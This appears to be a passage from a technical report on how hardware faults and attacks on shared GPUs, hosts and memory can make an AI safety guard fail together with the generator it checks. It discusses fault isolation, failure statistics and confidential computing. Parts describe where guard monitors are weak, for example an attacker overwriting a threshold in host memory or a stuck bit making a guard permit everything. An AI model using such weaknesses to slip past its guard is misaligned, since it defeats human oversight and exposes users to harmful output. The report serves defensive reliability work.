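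An ordinary LoRA guard does at least process the text again and compute its own keys and values. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, remove this repetition by applying the adapter only from the point at which the system calls it. If X stands for the numbers that represent the tokens, the keys K are

K = XW for tokens before that point,

K = X(W + Δ) for tokens from that point on,

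and the values follow the same pattern with their own matrices. The authors prove that the model's internal states before the call are identical with and without the adapter, so the guard can read the generator's cache and doesn't have to build its own. In Li and colleagues' tests this made the adapter's step up to 58 times faster. But the repeated computation had a side benefit. If a transient fault spoils one multiplication while the generator reads the prompt, an ordinary LoRA guard multiplies again and probably gets the right result. An activated adapter takes the wrong value from the cache.

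Errors can also pass from the guard to the generator when an activated adapter checks the prompt first and the generator reuses the cache from that check. Several adapters can read the same cache to check a reply for different problems. An operator who treats these checks as independent overestimates the protection, since one corrupted block can affect them all.

Two separate models on one GPU have their own weights and caches of intermediate results. What they do share depends on the method of sharing, and NVIDIA (2021) compares these methods in its user guide to Multi-Instance GPU. Streams, which are queues of work inside one program, share that program's address space, processors, caches and memory, and an error in one stream affects the whole program. The Multi-Process Service lets separate programs run at once and protects their memory from each other, but they still share caches and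 scheduling hardware, and an error in one can affect the others. With time-sharing, according to a comparison by NVIDIA, each program has its own address space but they all use the same computing resources. An inventory therefore needs to include the sharing method, because "same GPU" is too vague.

On small devices, the guard and the generator usually have to share hardware. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) notes that guards often run on the device itself, for example on a robot. In the delivery robot, whose processor and accelerator share memory, the guard's verdict, its threshold and both models' weights may all be in the same few memory chips.

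Multi-Instance GPU can separate a guard from a generator as well as it separates one customer from another. According to NVIDIA's guide, each instance has its own processors, cache banks, memory controllers and memory address buses. The power supply, clock and cooling are not on that list, so an operator should count them as shared unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise. The operator should also ask whether two instances can use the same physical memory chips. A "GPU instance" has its own share of memory, but an administrator can divide it further into "compute instances", which share that memory. An operator who confuses the two terms could put the guard and the generator in compute instances of the same GPU instance, where they would be much less separated than in two GPU instances.

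NVIDIA also advertises "fault isolation" for these partitions. According to its product page, this means that an application failure in one instance does not affect applications in other instances. This helps when a program crashes, but it does not guarantee protection from a voltage drop across the whole chip.

The last arrangement puts the guard and the generator on two GPUs in one server. *NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails on GPU Cloud* (Mitrasish, 2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, gives a typical recipe, which runs Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) on the first GPU and the classifier Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) on the second. Both start from the same software package, so they use the same version of the serving engine and its compiled code. Each GPU has its own copy of that code, so a flipped bit in one copy leaves the other intact, but a bug in the code affects both. The guard's verdict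 travels as a web message inside the server, through the host's processor and main memory.

Mitrasish's guide also shows why each check needs its own list. One of its output checks uses the generator to judge whether the retrieved documents support the reply. For this check, the guard and the generator are the same model on the same GPU, so the second GPU does not separate them.

| Resource | Probe | Activated adapter | Two models, one GPU | Two GPU instances | Two GPUs, one host |
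|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Shared up to the layer read | Shared, except the adapter's | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Request buffers and KV cache | Shared | Shared | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Arithmetic units and on-chip caches | Shared | Shared | Shared | Mostly separate | Separate |
| Memory chips and controllers | Shared | Shared | Shared | Separate controllers, ask about chips | Separate |
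| Address tables | Shared | Shared | Shared within one program | Separate | Separate |
| Compiled code | Shared | Shared | Often one version, perhaps one copy | Often one version | Often one version |
| Power, clock and cooling | Shared | Shared | Shared | Assume shared | Server's supply and cooling shared |
| Driver | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Host processor and main memory | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
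| Channel for the verdict | Through the host | Through the host | Through the host | Through the host | Through the host |

These entries are typical, but an actual system may differ. The last three rows are the same for all five arrangements because a second GPU still depends on the server that contains it. Removing those entries requires running the guard and the generator on separate hosts.

### What a shared cause costs

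The inventory shows what the guard and the generator share, but not how much each item matters. Engineers of industrial safety systems have a similar problem when one cause can disable both a device and its backup. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) distinguishes the root cause of such a failure from the coupling factor. If sand in a pipe wears out two valves, the sand is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that two similar valves are in the same pipe. The marked items in the inventory are coupling factors. They do no harm by themselves, but they let one fault reach both the guard and the generator.

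The most common way to put a number on this in the nuclear, railway and process industries, according to *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety Critical Railway Systems*, is the beta-factor model. Suppose each of two components fails with probability q, and a fraction b of those failures comes from a cause that disables both. The shared cause occurs with probability bq. Each component also fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − b)q, and both do so by coincidence with probability ((1 − b)q)². The probability that both fail is therefore about

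bq + ((1 − b)q)².

This example uses q = 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 requests, to keep the arithmetic easy. If nothing is shared, b is 0 and both components fail together once in 100 million requests. If b is 0.1, the first term is 0.00001 and the second is 0.0000000081, so both fail together about once in 100,000 requests. A fully independent second component would make the system 10,000 times safer than one component alone, but when a tenth of the failures are shared, the system is only ten times safer.

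The second term is so small that the improvement is roughly 1/b for any realistic amount of sharing. Making both components more reliable doesn't change that ratio much, although it does make all failures rarer.

Engineers estimate b in three main ways, the first of which is a checklist. The international safety standard IEC 61508 has about 40 yes-or-no questions on matters such as physical separation, differences in design, testing and staff training, and a table converts the score into b. The result is between 0.5% and 5% for logic solvers, the computers in a safety system. Hauge and colleagues criticise the checklist as insensitive, because an engineer can improve the separation between two components without changing the result. In an older approach, Humphreys' method, experts weight eight factors, and b can range from 0.01% to 30%.

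The third way is to count failures. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. Their values for b ranged from 11% to 20%, depending on the type of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's 2013 data handbook. Engineers who relied on the handbook had therefore been overestimating how independent their backups were.

| b | Source of the value | Both fail (q = 0.0001) | Improvement over one component |
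|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing shared | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 times |
| 0.01% | Lowest from Humphreys' method | 1 in 50 million | 5,000 times |
| 0.5% | Lowest for logic solvers in IEC 61508 | About 1 in 2 million | About 200 times |
| 5% | Highest for logic solvers in IEC 61508 | About 1 in 200,000 | About 20 times |
| 20% | Highest new value from Hauge and colleagues, for fire dampers | About 1 in 50,000 | About 5 times |

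Even good failure records don't give a precise value for b. Hauge and colleagues found 54 dangerous failures of level transmitters, instruments that measure how full a tank is. Thirteen of these occurred in three shared events, one of which disabled nine transmitters at once. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a b of 24%. Counting each event as only two failures gives 13%, and a third method, which depends on an assumed group size, gives 18%. The study also left out the safety systems' computers, partly because too few of their failures were recorded, so its values can't be applied directly to GPUs. Analyzing a guard with several values of b is therefore more honest than relying on one.

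The model also needs some adjustment for a guard. It assumes two similar components, but the dangerous case here is a generator that produces something harmful and a guard that permits it. A shared fault that turns the reply into gibberish, or makes the guard block everything, is a nuisance but should not count towards b. For a guard, b may therefore be well below the fraction of faults that affect both the generator and the guard, and only measurements of the guard's verdicts can show how far below.

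Known shared parts are better treated separately. Hauge and colleagues describe several shutdown valves that closed too slowly during a fire. At first this looked like an ordinary common-cause failure, but the valves all relied on one hydraulic power unit, which probably still had air in its lines after an overhaul. They recommend modelling a part like that as its own source of failure. If s is the probability that a part such as the shared GPU makes both models fail, the total becomes approximately

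s + bq + ((1 − b)q)².

With s = 0.00002, the guard and the generator fail together on average at least once in 50,000 requests, however small the other terms are. The operator can then use b for less obvious similarities, such as the same make of card or the same software version. A guard that reads the generator's activations or cache also belongs under s, because an error in the generator can reach the guard even if the guard computes correctly.

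### Why the model does not fit an attacker

The beta-factor model assumes that faults occur without regard to their consequences. If b is 1%, one failure in a hundred comes from a shared cause, and it may take a long time to occur. But an attacker who can disturb a shared part can target it every time, which brings the fraction close to 100%. The value of q doesn't predict failures under attack either, because it measures how often a component fails when no one is attacking it.

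A small b can be misleading. For example, the threshold in main memory adds almost nothing to b because a random fault will almost never hit its few bytes, but an attacker who controls the host can overwrite it.

For deliberate faults, the operator should record, for each shared item, whether anyone in the threat model can reach it, instead of a percentage. The power supply, for example, is out of reach in the chatbot company's data centre but within reach on the delivery robot. Until a test shows that a reachable item's protection works, the operator should assume that the attacker can use that item to make the guard and the generator fail together.

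## Measuring what a fault does to the guard's verdict

Whether a hardware fault changes the guard's verdict depends on which bit it corrupts, where in the guard the wrong number enters, and how close the input's score was to the threshold.

### One wrong bit on its way to the threshold

Many language models, and guards built from them, store their weights in BF16, a format with 16 bits per number. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent and seven give the fraction. If s is the sign bit, e the exponent bits read as a whole number, and f the fraction bits read in the same way, the value is

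v = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f/128)

for e from 1 to 254. An e of 255 stands for infinity or for "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined calculation such as infinity minus infinity.

The number 0.5 has s = 0, e = 126 and f = 0. Setting its top exponent bit adds 128 to e and produces 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping its lowest fraction bit gives 0.504, a change of less than 1%. Most weights lie between −2 and 2, where the top exponent bit is always 0. A fault that holds this bit at 1 therefore severely corrupts those weights, while one that holds it at 0 leaves them unchanged.

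For example, suppose a probe blocks a prompt when σ(wᵀψ + b) exceeds 0.5, and one of its weights is 0.5. For two harmful prompts, A and B, wᵀψ + b is 3 without a fault. This weight multiplies an activation of 1 for A and −1 for B.

| Flipped bit | Weight becomes | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 | 0.953 | 0.952 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.963 | 0.940 |
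| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 0.971 | 0.924 |
| Sign | −0.5 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Only the last flip changes a verdict. It makes the weight so large that the other terms no longer affect the verdict, so the probe only tests whether one activation is positive. The probe then permits B and blocks every harmless prompt for which that activation is positive. If an operator tested the probe only on A, the guard would look more certain than before.

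A smaller error can change the verdict when the score is close to the threshold. If the correct sum for A were 0.6, the score would be 0.65. The flipped sign would lower it to 0.40, and the guard would permit the prompt.

In a separate classifier, the wrong number usually has to pass through many layers first. Each layer receives a list x of n numbers for every token and typically outputs x + f(norm(x)), where f is the layer's own computation. The "x +" is the residual connection, which adds the layer's result to what the layer received. The normalisation, norm, rescales the list to a standard size. A common version divides by the root mean square:

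norm(x)ᵢ = gᵢxᵢ / √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n),

where the g's are trained weights. Suppose a fault adds an error E to one element of x. The residual connections carry E to all later layers, unless one of them happens to cancel it. If E is small compared with the other elements, normalisation barely changes and the score moves a little.

If the wrong element E is far larger in magnitude than the others, the root mean square is about |E|/√n. Dividing by it turns E into about ±√n (±64 when n is 4,096) before the multiplication by g, and shrinks the other elements to almost zero. If |E| exceeds about 1.8 × 10^19, its square is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. The chip treats the square as infinity, and dividing by infinity sets the whole list to zero.

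Normalisation therefore stops a huge error from growing, but it also erases the list's information about the text. The guard then returns nearly the same score for every input, or one of two scores depending on the sign of E. It blocks everything or permits everything, depending on which side of the threshold that score falls.

### Masked errors, crashes and wrong verdicts

An operator can classify a fault's effect by running the guard on the same input with and without the fault. The fault is *masked* if the verdict stays the same, even if the score changes. A *crash* is any run without a usable verdict: the program stops, takes too long, or returns NaN or a word that is not one of the guard's labels. The remaining outcomes are false blocks and missed blocks.

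Average accuracy is a poor summary of these outcomes. Suppose a test set has 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are harmful. A healthy guard that misses 5 of the harmful inputs and wrongly blocks 50 harmless ones has an accuracy of 99.45%. If a fault makes the guard permit everything, its accuracy falls only to 99%, but its missed-block rate, the share of harmful inputs it permits, rises from 5% to 100%.

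Averaging over faults can also hide the problem, because most faults do little. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials in which about three in every 10,000 weight bits of OPT-125M, a small language model, were flipped at random. The model stayed close to normal in most trials but collapsed in 26. In representative cases, flipping just one of those bits was enough to reproduce the collapse.

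Security metrics can behave in the same way. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flipped two bits in a random weight of the models that control AI agents, since ECC would normally correct a single flip. On average, this changed the success rate of prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the agent reads) by at most 1.6 percentage points. However, one fault, replayed on every task, raised the rate from 31% to 43% while the agent did its ordinary work as well as before. They picked that fault because it had already caused a security failure, so it shows how bad a single case can be, but not how common such cases are.

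### Which errors reach the output

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, studied soft errors, the wrong values that transient faults produce. They ran six models, from GPT-2 with 124 million weights to Llama 3.2 with 3.2 billion, on an NVIDIA A100. During each run, their software picked GPU instructions at random and flipped a bit in a register that each instruction was about to read. Many GPU instructions compute memory addresses, and a test that only changes weights would miss faults in those calculations.

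An average of 21.7% of runs crashed or produced at least one wrong token when one bit was flipped, compared with 85.6% when eight were flipped. Most of the increase came from crashes, possibly because a crash ends the run before a wrong answer can appear.

The outcome of an error depended largely on the type of instruction it affected. Errors in integer instructions mostly caused crashes, because these instructions compute addresses. Floating-point instructions, which process the model's numbers, accounted for 59% of the silent errors. The most vulnerable instructions were shifts, logic operations and address calculations, but models seldom use them. Matrix multiplication instructions run very often and were among the least vulnerable.

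Bit position mattered most for silent errors. The registers hold 32 bits, and the top half of a 32-bit floating-point number has the same layout as BF16. Flipping the top exponent bit caused silent errors in up to 23.4% of runs for GPT-2 and 24.2% for Llama 3.2. In one case, the flip changed a value from 0.2 to 6.8 × 10^37. The rate was around 1% or less for the fraction bits and lower exponent bits that the study tested. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) likewise concludes that the kind of bit affects the severity of a memory fault more than the fault rate does. Crashes depended much less on bit position and occurred at every position.

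Chai and colleagues also measured how often errors in different parts of the models changed the output. Errors that changed the result of a normalisation step did so in fewer than 2% of cases, compared with 3 to 6% for the main computations inside each layer. The final step, which turns the last list of numbers into a score for each possible token, was the most vulnerable part of every model, with a rate above 18% in the smaller Qwen3 model. They did not measure residual connections separately. A guard's verdict comes from that final step or from a small classifier in a similar place, where few later calculations can dampen an error. An operator who can protect only part of the guard should therefore include its last step.

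The six models shared no pattern in which layers were most sensitive to faults. The first layer of the larger Llama model was by far its most sensitive, with an error rate close to 30%, but the sensitive layers in other models were scattered. A ranking of layers from one model is therefore of little use for a guard built on another.

For tasks with right and wrong answers, Chai and colleagues used single examples that the model consistently got right without faults. This limits how well the results apply to guards, because it leaves out borderline inputs, where a small error is most likely to change the answer.

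### Borderline inputs

Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, included such inputs. They flipped one bit of a value in the KV cache of Qwen3-8B, in a block that many requests shared. Their main tests used the sign bit and the top fraction bit, which changed the replies without making them incoherent. They then counted how many correct answers changed and how many of those changes made the answer wrong. These are the results for the fraction bit:

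| Task | Correct answers that changed | Changes that made the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 13% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 6.0% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.53% | 59% |

A guard that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict is probably similar to the reasoning task, where faults often change the wording but usually not the conclusion. A guard that returns a single word is closer to the trivia task. Its output should rarely change, but because there are only two verdicts, any change to a correct verdict makes it wrong.

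Nearly all the harm fell on questions that the model sometimes got wrong anyway when it answered them 16 times with some randomness. In the trivia test, these were 11% of the questions and accounted for all 204 wrong answers. The equivalent for a guard would be inputs where its verdict varies between runs or its score is near the threshold. Attackers who disguise their requests tend to produce such inputs, so a test set of obvious cases will underestimate the effect of a fault.

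The wrong answers looked much like the model's ordinary mistakes, so the fault is hard to notice by reading them. Comparing them with earlier output doesn't help much either. In a further test, where the model had to follow a rule against giving medical advice, changing only which requests the GPU processed together altered 17% of the replies without making any of them wrong. Some bit flips led the model to break the rule after it had begun to refuse. The refusals in that test came from the generator itself, so the test didn't measure how often a fault would make a separate guard miss something it should block.

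### Bits that stay wrong

FlightLLM is a language-model accelerator built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. A configuration memory determines what those circuits do. If a bit in that memory flips, the circuit changes and can keep producing the same error until someone reloads the configuration.

In *Robustness against Faults in Configuration Memories of FPGA-based LLMs*, Gao, Yuan and colleagues simulated this as a stuck-at fault in one output bit of a vector unit, the block that multiplies and adds rows of numbers. They tested 17 of FlightLLM's 96 vector units. Both test models were classifiers, which makes the results more relevant to guards than results for text generation. Without faults, a BERT model that assigned sentences to one of six emotions was right 92.1% of the time, and a CLIP model that sorted images into 100 categories was right 77.4% of the time.

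About a third of the possible faults significantly reduced accuracy (34.4% for BERT and 32.3% for CLIP). Each unit produces a 16-bit result, and for BERT only the top five or six bits mattered. A bit stuck at 1 usually did more damage than one stuck at 0, because the wrong results were further from zero. Faults did more damage in the group of units that computed the first row of the result, which both models use to produce their answer. The same defect could therefore ruin a guard's verdicts and barely affect the generator, or the other way round, depending on how the chip divides the work.

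Gao and colleagues then trained a small classifier to detect faults from the main model's output scores. A healthy BERT model gives scores near 0 or 1, while a faulty one gives a wider mixture. The BERT detector, about 175 times smaller than BERT itself, raised a false alarm on 0.05% of healthy outputs and missed 0.1% of faulty ones. The CLIP detector did worse, with false alarms on 11.5% of healthy outputs and 1.2% of faulty ones missed.

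The proposed way to make the CLIP detector usable is to act only after three alarms in a row. This would give one false alarm every 742 predictions and detect a real fault after 3.07 predictions on average. The calculation assumes that successive alarms are independent, which is doubtful for a stuck bit, because a fault that escapes detection once may well escape again on a similar input. A guard would also have released some replies by the third alarm.

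The detector has been tested only on simulated faults of the kind it was trained on, all in bits that mattered. It might miss a fault that produces a confident, normal-looking "safe" verdict, particularly if the guard outputs one score instead of six. A hardware fault can also disable the detector itself. Gao and colleagues suggest duplicating it and mention the option of running it on a processor outside the FPGA, but they leave a detailed analysis of its own errors to later work.

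### Wrong numbers that look normal

Software can easily check results for NaN and infinity, but this would have caught only 1.01% of the corrupted values in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*. The paper simulated a GPU running 63 small arithmetic programs, with one permanent stuck-at fault at a time. Of about 600 million corrupted values, 50.68% were zeros and 48.31% were other valid numbers. Faults changed exponent bits less often than fraction bits, which helps explain why extreme values were rare.

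If a fault turns every product in wᵀψ into zero, the guard's score is σ(b) for every input. With b = −2, the score is 0.12 and the guard permits everything. A guard trained mostly on harmless text may well have a negative b, so zeros could cause more missed blocks than false blocks, although the simulation did not test this.

In the simulation, the programs' output memory started at zero, so a calculation that never ran left zeros behind. On an accelerator that reuses memory, the same fault might instead leave numbers from an earlier request, and the guard could return a verdict on the wrong text.

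Unlike the studies of those 63 programs, *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models, but during training rather than everyday use. Tyagi and colleagues simulated faults in the design of NVIDIA's H100, recorded more than 6,000 error patterns, and used them in 7,664 training runs of two GPT-2 models. In 57 to 76% of the runs, depending on the number format and model, the finished model predicted text about as well as one trained without faults.

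The other runs crashed or produced a worse model, sometimes without producing a NaN. With FP16, a 16-bit format, 16.7% of the smaller model's runs crashed and 11.0% finished with a measurably changed model. With FP8, an 8-bit format, 41.9% crashed and only 0.5% finished with a measurably changed model. Checking for NaN during training prevented many failures but could not detect those that produced no NaN. Some models that predicted text normally still did worse on later language tests.

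A guard trained on a defective GPU might still be damaged after the operator moves it to healthy hardware, and hardware tests on the new machine would pass. Checking for NaN takes little compute and is still worthwhile, provided that the enforcement point treats NaN as a block.

### One mistake or a lasting bias

Fault studies often concentrate on transient errors. *ReaLM* (2025), for example, sets permanent errors aside because they are relatively easy to detect. That is reasonable if someone regularly tests the chip for wrong results, but not if they check only that it still responds. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) describes an accelerator in a proton beam that returned the same wrong class for 39 inferences, at its normal speed and without an alarm. The cause might have been a corrupted constant or a stuck circuit, but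 the experiment could not establish which. A monitor that measures only response times would not detect a guard that failed in this way and kept answering "safe".

On a shared accelerator, the distinction also determines whether one fault can affect both the guard and the generator.

| Fault | Effect on the guard | Effect on the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Transient, in one of the generator's calculations | None, unless the guard reuses the generator's activations or cache | Usually one request |
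| Transient, in one of the guard's calculations | Usually one request | None, unless the generator reuses the guard's cache |
| Transient, in a weight that only the guard uses | Any request, until someone reloads the weight | None |
| Transient, in a cached block that both read | Requests that use the block | Requests that use the block |
| Stuck-at, in an arithmetic unit that both use | Potentially every request | Potentially every request |

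A stuck bit can let through many more harmful replies than a single transient error. Suppose the generator produces 1,000 harmful replies in a month and a fault-free guard misses 2% of them, or 20. One transient error in the guard's arithmetic would normally add at most one miss. A stuck bit that raises the guard's miss rate to 10% would let 100 through. If the same bit also weakens the generator's refusals, so that the generator produces 1,500 harmful replies, the guard would miss 150.

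A stuck bit in hardware that the guard and the generator share may affect them differently because their weights differ. For example, it may make the guard stricter and leave the generator's refusals unchanged.

### No missed-block rate for guard models

Most fault studies measure whether a general model still answers questions correctly or predicts text well. Rubey and colleagues come closest to measuring safety under random faults, but they put the faults in the agent's own model rather than in a guard. Gao and colleagues tested classifiers, but these sort emotions and images. No published study appears to have injected random faults into a guard model and counted how often it failed to block harmful content, although older research on toxicity classifiers may contain something similar.

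Existing studies give only a rough idea of what such a test would find. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) reports that relatively mild errors tend to disturb a model's reasoning and meaning, while severe ones can make its output collapse. If guards behave the same way, severe errors will often cause crashes an operator can see, and mild ones will cause more of the wrong verdicts that look plausible.

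An operator who wants a missed-block rate has to measure it by injecting faults into the actual guard in a controlled test. The test set should contain plenty of harmful inputs, including borderline ones, and the results should list the worst individual faults as well as the average.

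## Choosing how far to separate the guard from the generator

Separating the guard from the generator makes it less likely that one fault affects both, and each further degree of separation reduces the number of components they share.

| Degree of separation | No longer shared | Still shared | Added latency | Added cost | Access to activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process | Address space | The whole GPU, driver, host | None, except when the programs compete for the chip | None | Through a block of GPU memory that both programs can read |
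| Separate GPU partition | Processors, most caches, memory controllers | Power, clock, link to the host, driver, host | No transfer delay, but each model has fewer processors | A fixed share of the GPU, even when idle | Usually only by copying through the host |
| Separate GPU | The whole GPU and its memory | Server's power and cooling, driver, host | Usually far below a millisecond | Another GPU | Over a direct link or through the host |
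| Separate host | The server, including its driver and main memory | Building, network, administrators, chip design, software versions | Often below a millisecond inside a data centre | Another server, or part of one | Over the network |
| Separate host, different chip | Chip design, driver version, compiled code | Building, network, administrators, perhaps the memory's maker | As for a separate host | Second set of software, tests and spares | Over the network, perhaps with a change of number format |

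### From separate processes to different chips

Running the guard and the generator as separate processes needs no extra hardware. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) keeps their memory apart but doesn't contain crashes well. *When to Use MPS* warns that ending one program while its GPU work is unfinished can leave the others hanging, failing or working with corrupted data. A crashing generator could therefore spoil the guard's next verdict even if the hardware is sound. A busy generator can also slow the guard down, because MPS divides the computing units but not the caches or memory controllers, according to *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025).

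Partitions created with Multi-Instance GPU separate more of the chip. *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025) treats them as the practical upper limit of isolation on one NVIDIA GPU. But according to the scheduler paper, partitions still share the PCIe link to the host and the last-level TLB, a cache of recently used address translations. An error in that cache could in principle make the guard or the generator access the wrong memory address. *PAGE404* (2026) also describes research showing that information can leak between partitions that NVIDIA advertises as isolated.

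The fixed partition sizes are a more immediate problem. An A100 with 40 GB of memory can hold up to seven partitions, according to *Flex-MIG* (2025), and the usual sizes include 5, 10 and 20 GB. A guard with 8 billion weights in BF16 needs 16 GB for the weights alone, so it needs a 20 GB partition, which takes three of the GPU's seven compute slices. That leaves the generator at most 20 GB, too little for 10 billion BF16 weights plus a KV cache. GPUs with more memory relax this limit, but a generator that needs several whole GPUs cannot use partitions at all. Operators also have to stop the work in a partition before resizing it.

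Running the guard on a separate GPU prevents a stuck arithmetic unit or a flipped bit in one GPU's memory from directly affecting both models. Both models still depend on the host, and the Rowhammer attacks of 2026 reached the host from the GPU. The GPUs may not be fully isolated from each other either. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) describes leaks between GPUs connected by NVLink, NVIDIA's direct GPU-to-GPU link.

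Sending activations to another machine can take little time. One layer of a model with 70 billion weights might produce 8,192 numbers per token, or 16 KB in BF16. For 1,000 tokens that is about 16 MB, which a 100-gigabit network can carry in 1.3 milliseconds. Changing the serving engine to export the activations is probably more work than sending them.

A probe moved to another machine still depends on the generator's chip, because that chip computes the activations the probe reads. An error in the generator can also change the text of the reply, but a guard that reads the text still checks what the user would receive. Separation therefore helps guards that read text much more than it helps probes.

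A separate host can be cheap for a large operator. In the earlier example of a chatbot company with 250 servers, the guard does 5% of the computing, which is the work of 12.5 servers. The company could move the guard to 13 of its existing servers and would need to buy only spare capacity for busy periods. If one machine in 1,000 is defective, the chance that at least one defective machine runs the guard falls from about 22% to 1.3%.

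Moving the guard from 250 shared servers to 13 dedicated ones doesn't reduce the average number of wrong verdicts, because each guard server handles a larger share of the traffic (one thirteenth). But engineers can test 13 machines more thoroughly than 250, and a single defective server no longer runs both the guard and the generator it checks. Replies should pass through the guard's host on their way to the user, because an attacker who controls the generator's host can skip the guard if that host enforces the guard's verdicts.

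Running the guard and the generator on different chips removes the weaknesses of a shared design, and it lets an operator compare duplicate runs of the guard on different hardware. The main drawback is the engineering time. A second type of accelerator needs its own software and tests, and it may have early trouble like Meta had with its first AMD accelerators. Even quite different accelerators can use memory chips from the same supplier, so the operator should also check who made the memory. Rule checkers already get most of this benefit because they normally run on a CPU. Changing the chip doesn't correct mistakes that a learned guard picked up in training.

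### What confidential computing protects

To protect a customer's software from whoever runs the server, confidential computing runs it in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can extend this protection to the accelerator. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the main steps:

1. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a secret key.
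2. The GPU sends a signed report showing that it is genuine and runs the expected built-in software. This is called attestation.
3. The virtual machine encrypts its data, adds an authentication tag computed with the key, and places both in a buffer that the GPU can read.
4. The GPU computes the tag again. If the tags differ, the transfer fails with an error.

Both sides also count messages, so the GPU rejects an old message that someone sends again.

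Secrecy means an outsider cannot read the data, and integrity means an outsider cannot change it unnoticed. Encryption alone provides only secrecy. Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that changing encrypted traffic can introduce silent errors, which the tag is meant to catch. A guard depends mainly on integrity, because it can work correctly even if everyone knows its weights, but not if someone has changed them. Secrecy still helps by making it harder for an attacker to work out which inputs the guard will miss.

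The tags protect data only on its way to and from the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that code and data must be unencrypted in GPU memory for the chip to process them. If a bit flips there after decryption, or an arithmetic unit returns a wrong product, the tag checks don't detect the error. Attestation shows only that the GPU is genuine and has the right software, and a genuine GPU can have a defective multiplier. Confidential computing therefore does little against natural faults. NVIDIA lists self-testing during operation as a separate feature of its newer Rubin platform.

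NVIDIA's threat model covers software attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as a device attached to the PCIe or memory bus to read traffic. It excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip package to probe its high-bandwidth memory. NVIDIA doesn't list voltage or clock manipulation as either covered or excluded.

The memory bus is a weak point even though NVIDIA includes it in scope, because NVIDIA relies on the CPU's maker to protect main memory. According to SecurityWeek, researchers broke NVIDIA's GPU attestation with a memory-bus device costing under $1,000. Intel (2025) considers this type of attack out of scope, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. A customer should therefore assume that confidential computing will not stop someone who can open the server and attach equipment to its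 memory.

Since denial of service is out of scope, a hostile host operator can always stop the guard. The customer therefore has to make sure that no reply goes out without the guard's verdict.

Confidential computing also does not separate the guard from the generator if they run in the same virtual machine. Gu and colleagues note that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine effectively defeats the GPU's protection too. An agent that runs its own code in that machine would already be inside it. To be separated, the guard and the generator each need their own confidential virtual machine and their own GPU.

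NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent on whether two partitions of one GPU could be used instead. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) lists assigning part of a GPU to a virtual machine as a possible mode. The 2025 white paper describes only whole GPUs, but NVIDIA's product page advertises confidential computing with up to seven partitions on Hopper and Blackwell. A customer who needs partitions should ask NVIDIA to confirm that confidential computing works with them on the exact GPU and driver version.

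*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) describes the performance penalty of confidential computing as minimal. NVIDIA turns off the GPU's performance counters in this mode, so the operator cannot use them to monitor the guard. Traffic between Hopper GPUs over NVLink is unencrypted, though Blackwell encrypts it.

### A guard layer stacked on the chip

Small devices rarely have room for a second computer. *3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) proposes stacking a dedicated safety layer on the device's AI chip. The layer would receive the same inputs as the main chip and read its outputs and its activity, power and temperature sensors. "Shadow" models in the layer would look for unusual behaviour. If they detected an attack, failover software would replace the main model with a shadow model, which could use the device's backup sensors.

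The layer could also go beneath several chips as an interposer, a slab of silicon that connects them. The paper estimates that the safety layer would add 3.75% to the manufacturing cost of mid-range and high-end systems, and nearly 60% to that of the cheapest. The percentage varies so much mainly because the prices of the original systems differ by a factor of 20.

Only one of the four arrangements would need extra vertical wires through the main chip's silicon. The paper puts their area at no more than 0.47% of the chip, for 100,000 wires through a 150 mm² chip. That figure counts only the holes, which are 3 micrometres wide. The wires are 10 micrometres apart, so they would occupy 6.7% of the chip if designers could not use the space between them. The real figure is probably in between.

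The 3D Guard-Layer is a proposal. Kurshan and colleagues did not build a prototype or test the design under injected faults, and they report no detection rate or failover time. They claim the layer would shield the main circuits from electromagnetic pulses and its vertical power grid would protect against voltage disturbances. Both claims need testing, because an extra layer may weaken a pulse from one side but not a disturbance that enters through a shared power connection.

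Stacked layers may also share heat and power more closely than separate chips do. Heat from one layer may have to escape through the other, and hot transistors switch more slowly. A heavily loaded generator could therefore slow the guard layer and leave less margin before its results arrive late. A voltage drop could affect both layers unless each has its own regulator.

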